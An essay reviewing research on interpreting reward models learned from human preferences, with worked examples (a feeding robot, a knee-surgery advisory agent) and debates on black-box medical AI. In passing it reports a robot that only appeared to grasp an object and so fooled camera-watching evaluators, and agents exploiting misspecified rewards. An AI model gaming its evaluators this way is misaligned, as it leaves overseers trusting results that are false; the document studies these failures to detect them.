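Suppose a feeding robot moves its spoon from the table to the patient's chin and then to the mouth, where the attempt ends. The plain reward is 1 for reaching the mouth and 0 for everything else. As is usual in reinforcement learning, later rewards count for less, and here each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

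Now give each position an arbitrary number, called its potential: 10 for the chin and 0 for the table and the mouth. Make a new reward for each move by this rule:

new reward = old reward + 0.9 × potential of the new position − potential of the old position

| Move | Plain reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Table to chin | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Chin to mouth | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Wait at the chin | 0 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 |
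| Chin back to table | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

Feeding the patient is the best thing for the robot to do under either reward, even though the new one appears to reward the robot for holding food in front of the patient and punish it for feeding them. Feeding the patient earns a total of 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under the new reward and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the plain one. Under the new reward, holding the spoon at the chin forever earns 9 at first, then penalties (0.9, 0.81 and so on) that add up to 9, so the total is 0. Going back to the table earns 9 + 0.9 × (−10), which is also 0. The plain reward gives 0 in both cases too.

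This operation, called potential shaping, never changes which policies are best. It works with any potentials, so every sensible reward function has infinitely many strange-looking versions.

Whether people's choices can rule out the strange versions depends on what they compare. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited comparisons can determine if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Comparisons of whole trajectories from the starting point can't distinguish the two rewards in the table, because the totals are equal, but comparisons of fragments can. For example, between a clip of the move from table to chin and a clip of the move from chin to mouth, the plain reward gives a 73% chance of preferring the second, and the new reward gives practically none.

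Ideal data, with every possible comparison of fragments, would fix the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. The proof allows comparisons that nobody would ask for, such as a single step against an empty clip, while real annotators answer a limited number of questions and don't follow the formula exactly. Even ideal data contains nothing about events that can't happen during training. If those events become possible later, their predicted reward depends on how the neural network happens to generalise.

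Michaud and colleagues found a reward function that looked wrong but did no harm. In their small grid, an agent had to reach a goal block that appeared in one of two corners. They trained a neural network directly on the true rewards, which should be easier than learning from preferences. A saliency map suggested that the network wasn't detecting whether the agent had reached the block. They guessed that it output 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise, which works because the agent covers the block when it reaches it. To test this, they made images that would never occur in the task. The network output nearly 1 when they deleted the block. When they added a second block, it output nearly 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

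That is clearly the wrong rule, but agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. They even did well in a new version of the grid with two goal blocks, where the learned rewards were very different from the true ones. The researchers point out that this success was lucky. If the grid contained an object that erased all the goal blocks, the agent would go for that object and earn nothing by the true reward.

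So a developer who rejected every odd-looking reward model would throw away some good ones. By contrast, the feeding robot's reward model failed even though it relied on the right input and gave sensible values wherever a spoon normally goes.

### Simplifying a reward before reading it

If a reward function is a needlessly confusing version of a simple one, a computer could try to recover the simple version. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search through the potentials for an equivalent reward that is easier to read. One of their measures of readability favours rewards that are mostly close to zero, so that people only have to look at the exceptions. Another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. In the feeding example, the sizes of the rewards add up to 29 in the right-hand column and 1 in the plain one, so the first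 measure would favour the plain version.

The method worked well on rewards that the researchers had deliberately made confusing. In a ten-by-ten grid, they disguised a reward of 1 at a single goal square with potentials, including random ones, and the method recovered something close to the original. It was much less successful with reward models learned from preferences. In the grid, the learned rewards still looked very noisy after simplification, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the results were simpler than before but also noisy.

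Potential shaping can't remove the remaining noise, so it is probably a real error in what the reward model learned. In a raw reward model, a developer can't easily tell a harmless oddity from a fault, but simplification removes some of the harmless oddities.

Simplifying rewards has limits. Two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how easily an algorithm finds that policy, so in practice they may train different agents. A grid of coloured squares cannot show every reward in a realistic environment. Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every possible environment, which may be stricter than necessary. The rule about visible goal blocks is harmless in the original grid but disastrous in one with a goal-erasing object, so whether it is a fault depends on where the agent will work.

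### Would more comparisons find the same faults?

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that anyone needs to read a reward model. A single comparison of a spoon at the mouth with a spoon behind the head indicates the right answer, so perhaps developers should just collect better data.

Collecting more of the same data isn't enough. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. Hwang and colleagues went from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task, and their standard reward models barely improved. If the larger cube is red in every comparison, developers can't use another thousand such comparisons to determine whether size or colour matters.

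Broader training data helps more. Hwang and colleagues also trained one reward model on four tasks at once, with the larger cube red in two of them and blue in the others. On camera images with the colours swapped, this model was 53% accurate at the picking task, compared with 17% for the model trained on that task alone. That is a big improvement without any interpretability, but it is still close to chance. The researchers also knew that colour was the problem because they had introduced it themselves.

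An algorithm could choose the questions instead. Chen and colleagues tried two standard methods that pick the most informative comparisons, and often couldn't distinguish the results from those of ordinary training. Their own method, which sorts trajectories into a full ranking, had a higher average than ordinary training on all six tasks, though the statistical evidence is modest. Tien and colleagues tried asking about the agent's latest behaviour. They took ten new trajectories from the agent, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and retrained. They repeated this fifty times, but the reward misidentification remained. This is a little surprising, since the new comparisons should have included the behaviour that was going wrong, but Tien and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

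Developers can also look for faults in a reward model by training new agents on it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, freezing finished reward models and training new agents from scratch. In HalfCheetah, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of comparisons improved it but made the new agents worse. The researchers think this happened because the comparisons then came mostly from good running, which left the reward model with little data on the clumsy movements that every new agent starts with. In another small environment, averaging five reward models solved the problem.

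This test found a serious fault without anybody reading anything. But the researchers scored the new agents with the true reward. Developers who use PbRL normally don't have that reward, so they would have to watch the new agents and judge for themselves. Anyone who watched the feeding robot would notice a spoon behind the patient's head, so watching is probably enough to detect a fault that obvious.

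Detecting a fault isn't the same as knowing how to fix it, and this is where I think the case for interpretability is strongest.

Suppose a robot carries the spoon to the mouth but spills the food on the way. The reward model may have been trained on too few comparisons in which food fell, in which case the developers should collect more. Or its input may contain no information about the food. Tien and colleagues tested the second case by removing information about the food from the reward model's input, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. More comparisons would probably waste the annotators' time in that case, because they would be judging spills that the reward model can't detect. The developers need to add the missing input, and they will find that out faster if they can see what the reward depends on.

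## The view that tested performance is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century but still aren't sure why it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) uses these examples to argue that people can responsibly rely on a system they can't explain, provided careful testing shows that it works.

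If London is right, a hospital needs to find out whether patients who follow its knee agent's advice do better than patients who don't. It doesn't need to read the agent's reward model, just as a doctor doesn't need to understand how lithium works to prescribe it. This is the most serious challenge to Zhang and Kashima's first principle, because London accepts that patients' welfare matters but denies that interpretability is the way to protect it.

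### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London thinks treatments based on plausible explanations have often harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was false, but it took a series of clinical trials to show this. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. Researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them had higher rates of cancer and death than the control group.

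When doctors know little about causes, then, a well-run trial guides them better than a plausible explanation. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because people can understand it will miss some diagnoses that the more accurate system would have caught. According to London, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for these missed diagnoses.

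The usual counterexample is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This looks absurd, but hospitals were sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which was saving them. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported the case and preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct by hand. London replies that the network had correctly predicted who would die given the usual treatment. The mistake would be to use it to answer a different question, such as who needs intensive care. Hospitals should therefore test a system on one specific task and use it only for that task.

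This is a good reply for a system that makes predictions, but an agent trained by PbRL acts or recommends actions. Suppose patients with heart disease did well after knee surgery in the training histories because nurses watched them closely. An agent might learn to recommend surgery to such patients, even at a clinic with no nurses to spare. Checking its predictions against old records from the same hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone would also need to test what happens when patients follow the advice.

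London asks for roughly that. Before a hospital adopts a system, he wants trials that compare it with existing care on outcomes that matter to patients. He also wants tests on data from varied settings, and regular audits afterwards. So the feeding robot from Tien and colleagues' experiment doesn't count against his view. Its reward model predicted choices well, but he would test whether the robot fed the patient.

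The law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain draws nearly the opposite lesson from aspirin. He says that people who use answers they can't explain take on "intellectual debt", and that machine learning is making this debt grow quickly. If people don't know how a model reaches its answers, it is hard for them to tell when it is malfunctioning or when someone is manipulating it, especially when several such systems interact. Aspirin at least stays the same, whereas a hospital may retrain its agent every few months and would then have to test it again as if it were a new drug.

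In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position between these two. He argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Varied testing helps with new settings, but only if the testers anticipate what will be different. Michaud and colleagues' grid agent, which had learned the wrong rule about goal blocks, would have passed any test that didn't include an object that erases those blocks.

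### The same ends by other means

Maya Krishnan's "Against Interpretability" (2020) argues that people can get what they want from interpretability in other ways. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes Krishnan's answers to three problems.

One reason to want interpretable agents is that people need to justify relying on them, as a doctor does when following an agent's advice. Krishnan argues that this doesn't require an explanation, because a sufficiently reliable procedure is enough to justify a belief. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis, without knowing much about the retina.

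Krishnan also argues that people can find discrimination by looking at how outcomes are distributed, and can often correct it without understanding the model. The hospital could compare how often its agent recommends surgery to manual workers and to office workers with equally damaged knees. This would work well if the hospital thought of sorting patients by occupation, but it might not think of that if it had never considered kneeling at work. Even if it found a gap, it would still have to decide whether the gap was unfair.

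The last question is what to do when a person and a machine disagree. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the system took into account. Buijsman doubts this, because studies found that giving people such information improved their decisions little or not at all. The feeding robot is another reason for doubt, since a list of features would have included the spoon's position without showing that the reward model used it wrongly.

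Buijsman's main objection accepts that outcomes are what matter. An accurate system doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a person usually decides how to use its output in treating the patient, and people often ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Institutions also have to correct their mistakes, which is harder when nobody can see the reasoning behind a decision. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. So London could accept most of this objection, as long as the trial measured what happened to patients rather than how accurate the agent was.

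Another solution is to use the opaque system for a different task. Buijsman describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of determining whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that doctors already understand. He also describes a health insurer that lets software approve claims. An employee examines any claim the software scores low, without help from the software, so a person can always explain a rejection.

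The insurer's arrangement wouldn't suit the knee agent very well. A wrongly approved claim costs money, but an unnecessary operation can injure someone, so approvals would need reasons too. The sepsis arrangement is more promising. Clinicians could compare sequences of tests rather than treatments, and the agent could learn which scan to order next. The tiler's doctor would then decide about surgery and could explain the decision to her. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

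### Which decisions need a reason

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that a principle of explicability should apply to harmful actions rather than to whoever or whatever performs them. He asks his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would be odd to conclude from the first case that children must be explicable.

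Robbins's best example is software that classifies moles as cancerous or benign from pictures. If it classifies a mole as cancerous, the patient has a biopsy to find out whether it is. Dermatologists have rules of thumb about size, colour and shape, but they struggle to put into words what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody demands that they do. Robbins sees no reason to demand more of software that performs better. He adds that the software does worse on dark skin. This is a serious fault, but people find it by checking results for different groups of patients, not by asking for reasons.

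On this view, as on Vredenburgh's, Zhang and Kashima's principle is too broad as a claim about ethics, because it also covers agents that only perform low-stakes tasks, such as doing a backflip.

It can be hard to tell which uses are harmless. Robbins discusses software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and is about 30 seconds faster. He argues that it can't cause harm, since at worst it misses a case that the operator would have missed anyway. But he worries in a footnote that operators may come to assume that nothing is wrong when the software gives no alert. They could then miss a case they would otherwise have caught.

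Robbins is also much stricter than London about high-stakes decisions. He thinks machine learning shouldn't make any decision that requires an explanation, such as refusing a loan. Refusing surgery to the tiler would surely count too. He would still let institutions automate such decisions, but only with rules that people have written.

He bases this conclusion on what he calls a catch-22. An explanation of a loan refusal is useful only if someone can tell whether the reasons are acceptable. If the bank knows which reasons are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. If it doesn't know, it can't use the explanation to justify the decision.

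The argument doesn't work for PbRL, because knowing which considerations matter is different from knowing how much they matter. The hospital may know that pain, infection and kneeling are all relevant, but it can't write down how many months of pain are worth a 1% lower risk of infection, which is partly why it asks clinicians to compare histories. A hospital that couldn't have given the right weight for kneeling in advance can still use an explanation showing that kneeling has almost no weight. People can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones, as when they see that the colour of the sky shouldn't decide when a car brakes.

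Robbins may still be right that the agent shouldn't make the decision alone. He thinks explanations should give the person using a system, here the doctor, enough control to challenge or overrule it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes a less demanding requirement, a prima facie duty for developers to make algorithms explicable, which weightier considerations can override. This duty is meant to support both the autonomy of decision-makers and warranted trust among the people affected.

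### Asking more of machines than of surgeons

A surgeon who turned the tiler down would probably give her a reason, but it might not be the real one. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque. They worry that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent humans can be. Young (2022) describes research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who similarly conclude that people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions.

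This argument seems strong for PbRL. If the clinicians can't fully explain their own choices, it seems unfair to complain that a network trained on those choices can't be fully explained either.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because two things can be equally opaque without being equally worrying.

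People know roughly how other people go wrong. A tired carer might spill the soup, but wouldn't carry the spoon past a patient's mouth and hold it behind their head. Human mistakes also vary more from case to case. If two of the twelve clinicians ignored kneeling, a tiler assigned to one of the twelve at random would have a one in six chance of getting a clinician who ignored it, and she could ask for a second opinion. If the agent ignores kneeling, it does so for every tiler, and asking it again won't help.

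The tiler can also ask a surgeon, "Did you consider that I kneel for a living?" Even if the surgeon's original reason was a rationalisation, the question might change the decision. An agent with no input for occupation can't respond to it.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments for a double standard and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people. Because their position covers only those situations, it gives little support to a first principle for PbRL in general.

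London points out that software is much easier to evaluate than a clinician's brain. The hospital could give its agent a thousand patient histories, change only the occupation in each, and count how often the recommendation changes. A surgeon would not agree to such a long test. So there is a case for a double standard in testing as well, since a hospital can reasonably ask for more tests of a machine when they are easier to run.

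### When the annotators are the only standard

These arguments for testing all assume that someone can tell success from failure. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), Robbins separates outputs that people can verify from those they can't. A biopsy shows whether a mole was cancerous, and people can judge a chess move by whether it helps to win the game. But if software picks the best candidate for a job, nobody can check whether it chose correctly. The candidate may do well, but a rejected one might have done better, and reasonable people disagree about what "better" means.

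Developers can use PbRL for tasks with or without an independent measure of success. Christiano and colleagues could check their Atari agents against the game scores. They had no such check for the backflip, which counted as good if people thought it looked good.

A patient's survival is a strong test because it doesn't depend on the opinions of the people who trained the agent. Suppose an agent learned to treat sepsis from doctors' choices. If a large trial found that its patients died less often, that would be a powerful reason to use it, even if nobody could interpret its reward model. The knee agent needs another measure because worn knees are rarely fatal.

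Suppose that the hospital runs a trial with 600 patients, half of whom follow the agent's advice while the other half get the usual care. (The figures are invented.) After one year, the agent's patients report less pain. After five years, only 45% of them can kneel, compared with 60% of the others. The trial reveals the fault caused by stopping the histories after a year, without anyone having to interpret the agent. But this took five years, and about 45 of the agent's patients who can't kneel probably could have done so with the usual care. It also worked only because the hospital decided to measure kneeling, which it could have included in the clinicians' instructions if it had thought of it earlier.

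Testing the reward model against new choices by the same clinicians would be much quicker, but it is a far weaker test. If the new histories also stop after a year, the clinicians will miss the same thing again. Disagreement among the clinicians also weakens the test. In the earlier example, physiotherapy won 67% of the comparisons because most of the clinicians were physicians. A reward model that always predicts physiotherapy will match 67% of new choices, and no model can do better without information about who is answering. It would get the best possible score even if the surgeons were right about all of those patients.

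A developer can instead ask people to judge what the finished agent does. This would catch a fault as obvious as the feeding robot's, but would miss one they can't see. OpenAI's robot that only appeared to grasp an object would presumably have passed if the same evaluators had watched it through the same camera. A sensor in its gripper would have revealed the fault. Agreement with the evaluators shows at most that they approve of what the agent does, and they can be wrong.

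The sceptics' case is weakest where developers have most reason to use PbRL. If developers have a quick, cheap and reliable measure of success, they can usually train the agent on it directly and don't need people's preferences. They turn to PbRL when they lack such a measure, and then they also lack the best way to test the result. The main exceptions are outcomes that are too slow or expensive to train on but can still be checked once, such as the condition of patients' knees after five years.

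Independence also comes in degrees. The hospital could ask patients two years later whether they would choose the same treatment again. Their answers would still be preferences, but they would come from people who lived with the result and know things the clinicians didn't. This would be a much better test than another round of comparisons by the original twelve.

Many sceptics think that explanations can't take the place of an independent measure where none exists. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. Robbins compares a post hoc explanation to a translation from a language that nobody can read, and asks how anyone could know that the translation is accurate.

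People can test what the explanation predicts, as Michaud and colleagues did when they altered images to check their guess about the goal blocks. Such tests aren't conclusive, but they don't require anyone to read the network. Robbins's objection also excludes models that people can read directly, such as a reward model built as a small decision tree. He recommends avoiding opaque models whenever interpretability is a requirement.

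In another article, *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins argues that people shouldn't delegate evaluation to machines at all. This would rule out much of PbRL, since a reward model only evaluates. A hospital unwilling to go that far could at least show the clinicians what the reward model had learned. They might see a rule that gives kneeling almost no weight and say they never meant that. Another thousand pairs of one-year histories would not have shown them that rule.

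## The view that people should give reasons with their choices

The hospital could have asked its clinicians why they preferred one patient history to the other. Perhaps the patient in the history they preferred had less pain, avoided an infection and could kneel again, but the hospital recorded only their choice.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who picks one mushroom over another. You can infer from the choice which mushroom they like better, but not whether they like its colour, shape or weight. People usually fill such gaps with common sense. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) imagine a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. She probably wants small classes, and nobody would guess that she chose Brown because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard reward model lacks this common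 sense, so it treats every difference between the options as a possible reason.

If, in every pair the clinicians judged, the patient with more pain relief also had more physiotherapy appointments, a reward model couldn't learn from their choices whether they cared about pain relief or appointments.

If the agent happens to learn to rely on appointments, a post hoc explanation could report this faithfully, but no clinician thinks appointments are good in themselves. The tiler who asks why physiotherapy is better for her would get a correlation from the hospital's records instead of a reason.

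### Preferences and values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a philosophical version of this complaint in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should be aligned with those preferences.

One argument for this view is that values have content that a ranking leaves out. A clinician who calls a treatment negligent is describing it as well as condemning it. If she can only rank it below another treatment, the description is lost. People may also have values that can't be traded against each other at any fixed rate, but a reward model has to put everything on one scale.

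They also point out that the standard theory of rational choice covers how people should pursue their preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. If some clinicians preferred histories in which the patient never complained, the reward model would learn that preference as readily as it learned the preference for pain relief. A clinician who had to give a reason would need to defend the preference or hide it.

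Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which the people concerned should negotiate. This goes well beyond asking annotators for reasons, because if twelve clinicians explain their choices, patients still have no say. But before a hospital can negotiate its agent's standards with patients, somebody has to put those standards into words.

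### How reasons enter training

The simplest approach lets a reason change how much a choice counts. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, did this for a simulated racing car. They trained a world model, a learned simulator of the car and track, on recordings of earlier drives. A person then drove inside the simulator for about five minutes and answered 500 questions about pairs of clips from those drives.

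The person first said whether each clip was safe. If only one was, it won automatically, and the reward model was trained to give it a 100% chance of being preferred. If both were safe, the person picked one, and the reward model was trained to give that clip a 75% chance. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 75% corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two clips' returns. No finite gap gives 100%, so training keeps pushing the returns of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

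The resulting car drove onto the grass significantly less often than cars trained on plain choices. It slowed down for bends, and its average score was lower. Giving reasons added less than a second to each question, which took about eight seconds in total. However, Kazantzidis and colleagues chose the 100% and the 75% themselves, so the researchers decided how much safety mattered, even though the annotator said what was unsafe.

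Peng and colleagues use reasons to create extra training examples. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues where the larger cube was always red, an annotator might say she preferred a trajectory because the robot handled the larger cube. Peng and colleagues' algorithm would add a copy of the comparison with the colours swapped and her answer unchanged. The reward model could then no longer get both examples right by using colour. In their tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, this approach needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, and in a user study it didn't significantly increase people's effort.

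But the algorithm treats anything people don't mention as irrelevant to that choice. If no clinician mentions kneeling, it will swap the patients' ability to kneel, keep the clinicians' answers and train the reward model to ignore kneeling. This could make the tiler's problem worse.

Jakob Karalus proposed in 2024 that annotators also mark the individual steps of a trajectory that mattered. A clinician, for example, could mark the month when an infection set in. He tested the idea with simulated annotators, and the agents learned faster.

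In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), participants watched pairs of videos of a robot moving among people, chose the better video in each pair and could explain the choice in their own words. One wrote that the robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace." From this, GPT-4 identified two features the participant liked, a large distance from people and a low speed. A search program then found the part of the video where each feature was most pronounced. The reward model learned to score that part higher if participants liked the feature and lower if they complained about it.

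Twenty participants gave 400 choices with the option of explaining them, and another twenty gave 400 choices without explanations. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained without them. GPT-4 identified the features in people's explanations correctly 86% of the time, but about 12% of the time it reported a feature that the person hadn't mentioned. Most of its mistakes fitted the robot's general goal, which the researchers had described in the prompt. This is a little worrying, because mistaken reasons that sound sensible are hard to spot.

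### A reward model trained on choices and reasons

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) train one network to predict both an annotator's choice and the reason for it. A simulated robot drives to a goal around obstacles. Annotators compared 350 pairs of drives and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The researchers don't say how many annotators there were or who they were. They also wrote the list of reasons, so an annotator with a different reason had no way to give it.

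The network first turns measurements of each step, such as the distance to the goal, into an internal summary. It then has two separate outputs, one for the reward and one for the probability of each reason. Training reduces this total:

total penalty = choice penalty + 0.2 × reason penalty + 0.001 × size penalty

The choice penalty is the usual Bradley–Terry one. If the two drives have returns of 2 and 1 and the annotator picked the first, the penalty is 0.31. The reason penalty adds a similar term for each possible reason. If the network gave "safe clearance" a probability of 80% and the annotator ticked it, that adds −ln(0.8), or 0.22. If the network gave "shorter path" 30% and the annotator didn't tick it, that adds −ln(0.7), or 0.36. The size penalty grows when rewards are large or change sharply from one step to the next. With a size penalty of 5, the total is 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.58 + 0.001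 × 5, or about 0.43.

The size penalty is there because choices alone don't determine the reward for each step. The penalty closely resembles Jenner and Gleave's two measures of readability.

Nayak and colleagues then trained the robot on a hand-written reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned one. Three people also compared the robots' drives without knowing which method had produced each one.

| What the reward model learned from | Reached the goal safely (0.1 / 0.2) | Preferred in blind comparisons (0.1 / 0.2) |
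|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Choices and size penalty | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Reasons clearly helped compared with choices alone. But the size penalty helped at least as much, and it didn't require anyone to give a reason. Adding reasons to the penalty made almost no difference in the blind comparisons, though the robot with all three did keep slightly further from obstacles. Nayak and colleagues say their reward model is more interpretable, but they didn't test whether anyone understood it better.

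### Letting people edit what the model inferred

Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model guess people's reasons, then ask people to correct the guesses. For films, their method works like this:

1. A language model looks at pairs of films and writes reasons someone might have for choosing each.
2. It condenses these into ten dimensions with names such as "emotional depth" and "action intensity".
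3. It compares films on each dimension. *The Color Purple* ends up high on emotional depth, and *Meet the Spartans* ends up low.
4. A second model represents each film as 4,096 numbers. An algorithm finds the direction in those numbers that best matches the scores for each dimension.

Ten named weights describe a person's taste in films, and people can read and change them. After each choice, the program displays three inferences, for example that the person loves emotional depth.

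The researchers tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices, another could also keep or remove each inference, and a third could move each inference along a five-level scale. The table shows how many percentage points prediction accuracy changed on choices left out of the training data.

| Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
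|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding people's decisions to keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding people's ratings on the five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions produced the largest gains, before any editing. Editing helped most when the program had only a few choices to learn from. Every change except the −0.7 was statistically significant.

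People preferred summaries of their tastes that reflected their edits, even in the film group where keeping or removing inferences hadn't improved accuracy. Clinicians' approval of a summary therefore wouldn't be enough to show that a hospital had captured their reasons.

Ten or fifteen dimensions may also be too few for some purposes. In the researchers' analysis of chatbot responses, fifteen dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for ten dimensions on films. They didn't run an experiment on chatbot responses with people.

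### Naming values and weighing them

Another way to make a goal readable is to separate what each value means from how much each person cares about it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) ask which of two trajectories is better by a named value, such as safety, and which the person prefers overall. Answers to the first kind of question train a separate reward model for each value, and answers to the second determine the weight given to each value.

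For the knee agent, the values might be pain relief, safety and mobility. Suppose physiotherapy scores 1, 3 and 1 on these, and surgery scores 2, 1 and 3. For a retired patient with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted total is 2.2 for physiotherapy and 1.5 for surgery. For the tiler, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the totals are 1.4 and 2.4. The two patients agree about what each treatment does but weigh the values differently. The hospital's original reward model combined the physicians' and surgeons' choices into a single gap, but with a separate weight for each value, such a disagreement would be visible.

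The algorithm also groups people with similar weights and learns a policy for each group. In one test, 15 simulated firefighters gave different weights to professional caution and to saving lives whatever the risk. The method predicted their overall preferences with 97% accuracy. In another, 28 simulated car users weighed reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The method predicted their overall preferences with 91% accuracy, but it was only 75% accurate in judging which trip was more comfortable.

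The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. That may be reasonable for "safety" in a hospital, but "mobility" could mean walking to the shops to one patient and kneeling all day to another. The tests involved no humans, so they don't show how serious this problem would be.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) also learn what each value means from comparisons, but they infer how much weight an agent gives each value from its behaviour. They tested this on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers who cared about fuel, comfort and travel time. Real behaviour would be harder to interpret. If the tiler put off surgery because she couldn't afford three months without work, an algorithm might infer that she didn't care about her knee.

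### Writing the goal down

Developers can also state principles before anyone makes a choice. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a language model compare responses according to written principles, and used its choices instead of human ones to train for harmlessness. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for its Claude models that gives reasons for many of its principles. Anthropic says Claude uses this constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

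A rubric is a more detailed version of the same idea, a marking scheme that gives points for specific things. A rubric for the knee agent might give 5 points for considering the patient's work and 3 for explaining the risk of infection. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained language models on questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric, and used another model to do the marking. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes a related method, in which the model uses rubrics to compare its own responses.

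The tiler could read such a rubric before the agent had treated anyone and complain that it doesn't mention kneeling. That is a big advantage over waiting five years for the results of a trial.

But developers turned to preferences because they couldn't write down what they wanted. A rubric is easier to write than a formula because the model applying it can interpret ordinary words such as "takes account of". Somebody still has to decide that the patient's work is worth 5 points and infection 3, and clinicians are bad at stating such trade-offs. It seems sensible to let people write the criteria and use their choices to set the weights, much as the work on named values does. Researchers can also extract principles from choices people have already made, but these principles describe patterns in the choices, and the annotators might not defend them.

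### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

People often don't know why they chose something. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast, automatic intuitions drive most moral judgments. If that is right, a clinician may pick a history on instinct and then make up a respectable reason. If the hospital trained a reward model on such reasons, the model could match what clinicians say but predict their choices poorly.

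The hospital can test a stated reason. If a clinician says she preferred a history because the patient avoided infection, the hospital can later show her the same pair with the infection moved to the other patient. If she still picks the original history, infection probably wasn't decisive. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked more broadly whether people's corrections helped predict other choices. The corrections helped for moral dilemmas, but for films they helped in only one of the two formats. So stated reasons can be informative, but developers can't assume they will be for a new task.

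It also helps to make giving reasons optional. Holk and colleagues told participants to leave the box blank if they weren't sure why they preferred a video, and participants explained 61% of their preferences. Requiring an explanation would presumably have produced more reasons, but of lower quality.

A rationalisation can still be useful. The tiler wants to know what justifies the recommendation, which may differ from what a clinician was thinking. If the clinician chose on instinct but sincerely stands by infection risk as a reason, the tiler can ask whether her own risk is high. But the clinician can't cite infection risk to her and ignore it for everyone else.

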